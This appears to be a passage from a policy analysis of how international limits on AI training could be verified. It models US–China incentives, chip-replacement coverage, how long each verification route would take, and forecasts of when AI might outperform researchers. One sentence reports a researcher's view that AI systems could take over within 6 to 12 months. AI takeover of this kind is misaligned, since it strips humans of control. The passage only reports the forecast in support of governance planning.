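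Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, says American officials should be able to tell which country each exported chip goes to. Current technology is much closer to doing that than to verifying a limit on training.

### An agreement between the United States and China

American law cannot require Chinese data centres to accept inspectors, so verifying both countries' computing would take an agreement between them. Two governments can bargain more easily than millions of website owners. But each would have to accept checks on itself to get checks on the other, and neither knows how the other would use a secret advantage.

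Suppose a limit on training that both countries obey is worth 8 to each, and no limit is worth 3 to each. A country that secretly breaks the limit while the other obeys gets 10, so without checks both have a reason to cheat. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, the agreement collapses, and the cheat gets 3. Cheating is then worth

10(1 − *d*) + 3*d* = 10 − 7*d*

which is less than 8 once *d* exceeds about 29%. Imperfect checks would be enough. But if secret cheating could bring a permanent military advantage worth 50, *d* would have to exceed 89%. People who disagree about how good verification must be are often disagreeing about the size of that prize.

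Even with adequate checks, two countries still face a coordination problem. Suppose one values opening its data centres at 8 if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, and values staying closed at 3 either way. Opening first makes sense only if it thinks the other is more than 37.5% likely to follow. The countries can reduce the risk by taking small steps at the same time. For example, each could admit inspectors to one data centre in the same week, then expand the arrangement if both had complied.

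The 2026 summits have produced some contact but nothing of this kind. After a September meeting, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

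The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. It would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips or estimate the size of a training run, but they can't measure whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or merely approved it. The incident channel is more useful for now because each government can use it to begin learning whether the other reports honestly.

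Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The independent checks could create demand for verification equipment if the members agree on what to check and who may do it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the two could make a joint announcement there and neither would have to go first. Without them, the compact's members could still develop shared equipment and train inspectors, but the compact would leave out the two countries whose rivalry makes verification most valuable.

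The Chip Security Act could help such an agreement, since it would give companies experience with location checks and might produce a partial record of where exported chips went. But it could also hinder one, because its purpose is to keep American chips out of China. Chow reports that the Chinese embassy has already condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains. Chinese officials who know the technology as an American enforcement tool will be slower to accept it in their own data centres. Equipment for a treaty would probably need a separate design that both countries could inspect, even if it used the same methods.

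## Estimating whether AI verification would arrive in time

Even if every AI chip sold after December 2026 could prove what it was computing, older chips that could not would still provide about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers by then, while others think similar abilities are decades away. Whether verification arrives in time depends on when it covers enough of the world's AI computing power and when AI reaches these abilities. Both dates are uncertain, and it helps to estimate them separately.

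The date of arrival depends on how long four steps take:

1. **Design:** engineers develop the mechanism and test it against attackers.
2. **Rule-making:** a legislature, regulator or group of governments decides what owners must install.
3. **Production:** factories start making compliant chips or equipment.
4. **Replacement:** compliant chips come to make up enough of the total.

Rule-making can happen alongside design, so only the longer of the two adds to the total. The total should be compared with a range of dates by which verification may be needed, because forecasters disagree by more than twenty years.

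### How fast new chips replace old ones

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, a fraction *r* of legacy chips retires each year, and a share *q* of new computing power complies with a verification rule. After *t* years, the legacy chips still in use have (1 − *r*)ᵗ of their original computing power, while the total has grown to *g*ᵗ times its original size. Legacy chips therefore make up ((1 − *r*)/*g*)ᵗ of the total. The rest is newer, and a share *q* of it complies, so coverage is

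*q*(1 − ((1 − *r*)/*g*)ᵗ)

If total computing power doubles each year, a tenth of legacy chips retire each year and all new chips comply, then legacy chips provide 0.9/2 = 45% of computing power after one year. Compliant chips provide the other 55%, rising to 80% after two years and 91% after three.

Growth is currently faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It had roughly tripled in 2025, so growth has slowed a little. Sales have grown at a similar rate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that a tenth of legacy chips are retired each year.

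| Yearly growth | Share of new computing power that complies | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 100% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 2.6-fold | 70% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 55% | 80% | 91% |
| 2-fold | 70% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| None | 100% | 10% | 19% | 27% |

Fast growth raises coverage because new chips soon outnumber old ones. But coverage can never exceed *q*, so after two or three years, who complies matters more than how fast the total grows.

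The United States alone could achieve a *q* of roughly 70%. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If every country except China complied, *q* would be about 90%. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips sent abroad, which leaves at most 18% of new computing power once China is excluded. After three years at current growth, the Act would cover about 17% of the world's total. That may be enough to enforce an export rule, but it is far too little to enforce a limit on training.

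The retirement rate has little effect on coverage while growth is fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, because most of the world's computing power comes from chips sold in the past two years. If no legacy chips retired, three-year coverage at current growth would fall only from 96% to 94%. A chip counts as retired here only when it stops working. If a cloud company sells its old chips to a smaller firm, they are still legacy chips, and inspectors will find them harder to trace.

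A treaty that caps total computing power would slow its own verification if it relied on new chips to verify the cap. With no growth, new chips only replace worn-out ones, and coverage reaches 27% after three years (last row of the table). A collapse in AI investment would have the same effect.

### The chips left over

High coverage can still leave a lot of computing power unverified. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of 2026. If all chips sold from then on complied, about 38 million H100-equivalents of legacy chips would still be in use three years later. For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

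How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop anyone from secretly overtaking the leading developers, legacy chips become less of a threat as the leaders' computing power grows. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as designing a biological weapon, the threat can increase because better methods reduce the computing power needed. Suppose training a model with that ability now takes 1 million H100-equivalents for three months, and the number needed halves every year. After three years, 125,000 would be enough, and the remaining legacy chips could train about 300 such models at once.

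Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for this kind of progress in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a rule that covers only the largest sites would miss clusters that could be dangerous in combination.

A late start makes the problem much larger. The next table shows the position at the end of 2029 if all chips comply from a given date and computing power doubles each year. It assumes doubling because the current growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, may not last. At that rate, the world would have about 914 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 550 watts per H100-equivalent in the last year it covers. At 550 watts each, 914 million would need about 500 gigawatts, eight times what the forecast projects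 for AI data centres in that year. Chips will become more efficient, but probably not by enough to sustain that growth.

| First sale of compliant chips | Coverage at the end of 2029 | Legacy chips still in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 91% | 38 million |
| End of 2027 | 80% | 84 million |
| End of 2028 | 55% | 187 million |

Each year of delay more than doubles the number of legacy chips that somebody has to retrofit, guard or scrap. Most will probably belong to a few companies. If five companies still own 71%, agreements with them could cover 27 million of the 38 million chips in the first row. The other 11 million would be spread among many owners, and are still nearly three times as many as the three developers had at the end of 2025.

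### What published estimates assume

Design times are much less certain than replacement times. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading chip companies could make the hardware secure enough with 18 months to 4 years of work. It proposes starting with firmware on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and finally tamper-proof. If the companies had started when the report came out in January 2024, they would have finished by January 2028 even in the slow case. But the most ambitious design was still a proposal in March 2026, so it is better to count from when serious work starts. If that happens in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

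Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their summary table lists such rules as unverifiable now but verifiable given five years. They are less hopeful about detecting computing emergencies ("maybe") and regulating AI-enabled weapons ("limited"). One of their schemes combines specialised monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could analyse secret material without taking it away. Data centres could add this hardware around their existing chips, so the scheme wouldn't have to wait for those chips to go out of use.

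Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy, which makes their conclusion more convincing. But they also assume that governments will try hard, and DNSSEC shows that a workable design can exist for a long time before anyone acts on it.

A more pessimistic 2026 forum post estimates that wide deployment of tamper-proof chips is 6 to 12 years away, with 3 to 7 years for development and 3 to 5 for replacement. The development estimate takes 4 to 8 years, a figure the post attributes to the full CNAS report, and subtracts a year for progress since 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 18 months to 4 years in CNAS's own summary. The longer range is safer for planning if the hardware has to withstand a hostile state, because hardware can pass its designers' tests and still fail against a determined attacker.

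The forum estimate's replacement time looks too long. It assumes that computing power grows 1.65-fold a year, at which rate factories would need 1.4 years to make as much as the world already has. It then raises this to between 3 and 5 years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. At the current growth rate, the 1.4 years would be only about nine months. Even the AI 2027 forecast, which the estimate cites for the 1.65-fold figure, projects that the world's total computing power will more than double each year.

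Even if manufacturers can make enough new chips, owners may not give up old ones that still work. AI 2027 expects the total cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall to $15,000 in its last forecast year. At that price, replacing 52 million would cost $780 billion. Owners could reuse some of what that covers, such as buildings, but the remaining cost would still be too high for many to scrap working chips voluntarily.

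The same forum estimate falls to between 3 and 8 years if verification uses retrofitted equipment and regular inspections instead of tamper-proof chips. Most of the reduction comes from settling for tamper-evident hardware.

The next table adds up the time each step takes for three routes. The design time for tamper-proof chips comes from CNAS, and their replacement time is how long the formula gives for reaching 90% coverage if all new chips comply. The other figures are rough assumptions, meant to be replaced with better estimates.

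| Route | Design or rule-making, whichever is longer | Production | Installation or replacement | Total | Ready if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware location checks and inspections | 6–12 months | None | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Monitoring equipment beside existing chips, with inspections | 1–3 years | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 2.5–6 years | Mid-2029 to end of 2032 |
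| Tamper-proof chips | 1.5–4 years | 1–2 years | 2–3 years | 4.5–9 years | Mid-2031 to end of 2035 |

If tamper-proof chips took eight years to design, the last total could reach 13 years, or the end of 2039. They also need their own production step, because a mechanism inside the chip can only be added in a new generation of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would stop essential operations unless it received up-to-date permission, so an attacker could not succeed by defeating just one.

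All three totals assume governments take no more than a year or two to write the rules. That is plausible for a national law, but a treaty between rival countries could take longer than all the engineering.

### When verification would be needed

An export rule on chips needs verification now, because smugglers are already moving them. A limit on training needs it before developers can build the systems the limit is meant to prevent, and forecasts of when they will be able to vary widely.

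The prominent forecast with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

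Their biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. But METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which would support a much less dramatic forecast.

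Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. This agreement provides limited reassurance because most of the methods extend the same burst of recent progress. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026, and the researchers could not settle on an explanation for the error.

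In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that some other prominent observers expect rapid progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

A larger and more formal survey points to a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May, of when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median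 expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

The 25% applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century. Multiplied by the 80%, it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

The two forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. A system could automate AI research while remaining worse than a good lawyer or too expensive for ordinary office work. Automated AI research is the more relevant event for a limit on training, because it could speed up everything that follows. The panel also answered six months before Lifland and colleagues published their update.

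The panel may be underestimating the pace, judging by one of its short-term forecasts. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours. This is only one benchmark and is weak evidence about most other occupations, but it is a reason to plan for dates earlier than the panel's median.

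One person's forecast can also change by decades. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo's median date moved from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. Kokotajlo was early to take short timelines seriously, but a forecast that can shift by twenty years within a year is a poor basis for scheduling a decade-long hardware programme.

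A median forecast is the wrong date to plan around, because the event has an even chance of coming sooner. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Lifland and colleagues are right, and otherwise rules out AI that beats top experts before 2028. It should still put the chance of such AI before 2028 at between 9% and 16%, which is high enough to justify preparing whatever could be ready by then. The three-in-four chance that they are wrong is a reason to start at the same time on hardware that takes longer to develop, because it could still be ready before it is needed.

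### What could be ready by each date

| Date of need | Whose forecast it reflects | What could be in place | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | A registry, inspections of large data centres, and location checks on some chips | Proof of what a hostile state's chips have computed |
| 2030 | Patel | Monitoring equipment in many large data centres, if work starts now and goes well | Coverage of small, scattered or undeclared sites |
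| 2039 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, at the 25% point | Tamper-proof chips providing nearly all computing power in countries that take part | Coverage of countries that refuse, and possibly everything if design takes eight years |

Only the first route could be ready by the end of 2027, and only if everything goes well. It could show where most declared chips are, but it would provide weak evidence if a government were determined to cheat.

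Whether verification is ready by 2030 depends largely on when work begins. Monitoring equipment could be ready by mid-2029 in the fast case, so an 18-month delay would push it to the end of 2030 even if nothing else went wrong. Tamper-proof chips would go on sale around mid-2029 at best. At current growth, they would then provide about 80% of the world's computing power by the end of 2030. In the slow case, none would be on sale until the end of 2032.

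If verification is needed in 2039, there is time for nearly everything, even if the first design fails. But governments might treat the later date as a reason to wait. If they began in 2032, tamper-proof chips would take 4.5 to 9 years and be ready between 2036 and 2041.

### What could shorten the wait

Firmware is the quickest way to cover legacy chips. If an update reaches half of them immediately, coverage starts at 50% instead of zero. After a year at current growth, with all new chips complying, it is 83% instead of 65%. But the updated chips count as covered only for claims that firmware can support, such as a rough location. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that firmware mechanisms may fail against sophisticated physical attacks, so a single coverage figure for a training limit would be misleading if it combined the updated chips with tamper-proof ones.

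If governments allowed occasional inspections, they could start with tamper-evident hardware, as CNAS suggests, and postpone the hardest part of the design. The delay would then come from getting governments to agree to inspections rather than from engineering. This approach makes sense if verification is needed soon, because governments can change their minds in weeks and redesigning a chip takes longer.

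Emergency powers could also shorten rule-making to weeks. A government could order owners to register their chips, install an update and admit inspectors, or to switch off legacy chips that nobody can monitor. However, factories still couldn't make chips that hadn't been designed yet. A deadline as short as Chrome's 102 days would be realistic only where owners already had a secure way to update their chips. The orders would apply only within the country, although a country that supplied the chips could put conditions on updates and repairs abroad.

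Governments could require mechanisms in new chips before deciding how to use them. CNAS points out that the features could stay inactive until needed. Compliant chips would then accumulate while diplomats negotiate. While the world's computing power is doubling each year, starting a year earlier cuts the stock of chips without the mechanisms by more than half. Buyers would reasonably worry about what a later government might activate, so the law should specify which functions the hardware may contain.

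AI may speed up the design work. If the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues infer for AI research also applied to chip security, design work that would otherwise take four years would take about 2.4. Factories, delivery and inspections would speed up much less. The time saved would help, but the same AI progress would also bring forward the date by which verification is needed.

A pause in advanced AI development would help more because it would postpone the need for better verification. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. At first, governments would have to check compliance with inspectors, power readings and reports from employees, because no better mechanism would be ready. The pause should stop the sale of non-compliant chips but allow compliant ones to replace them. If it stopped all chip production, non-compliant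 chips would keep their share of the world's computing power, and verification would be no closer when the pause ended.
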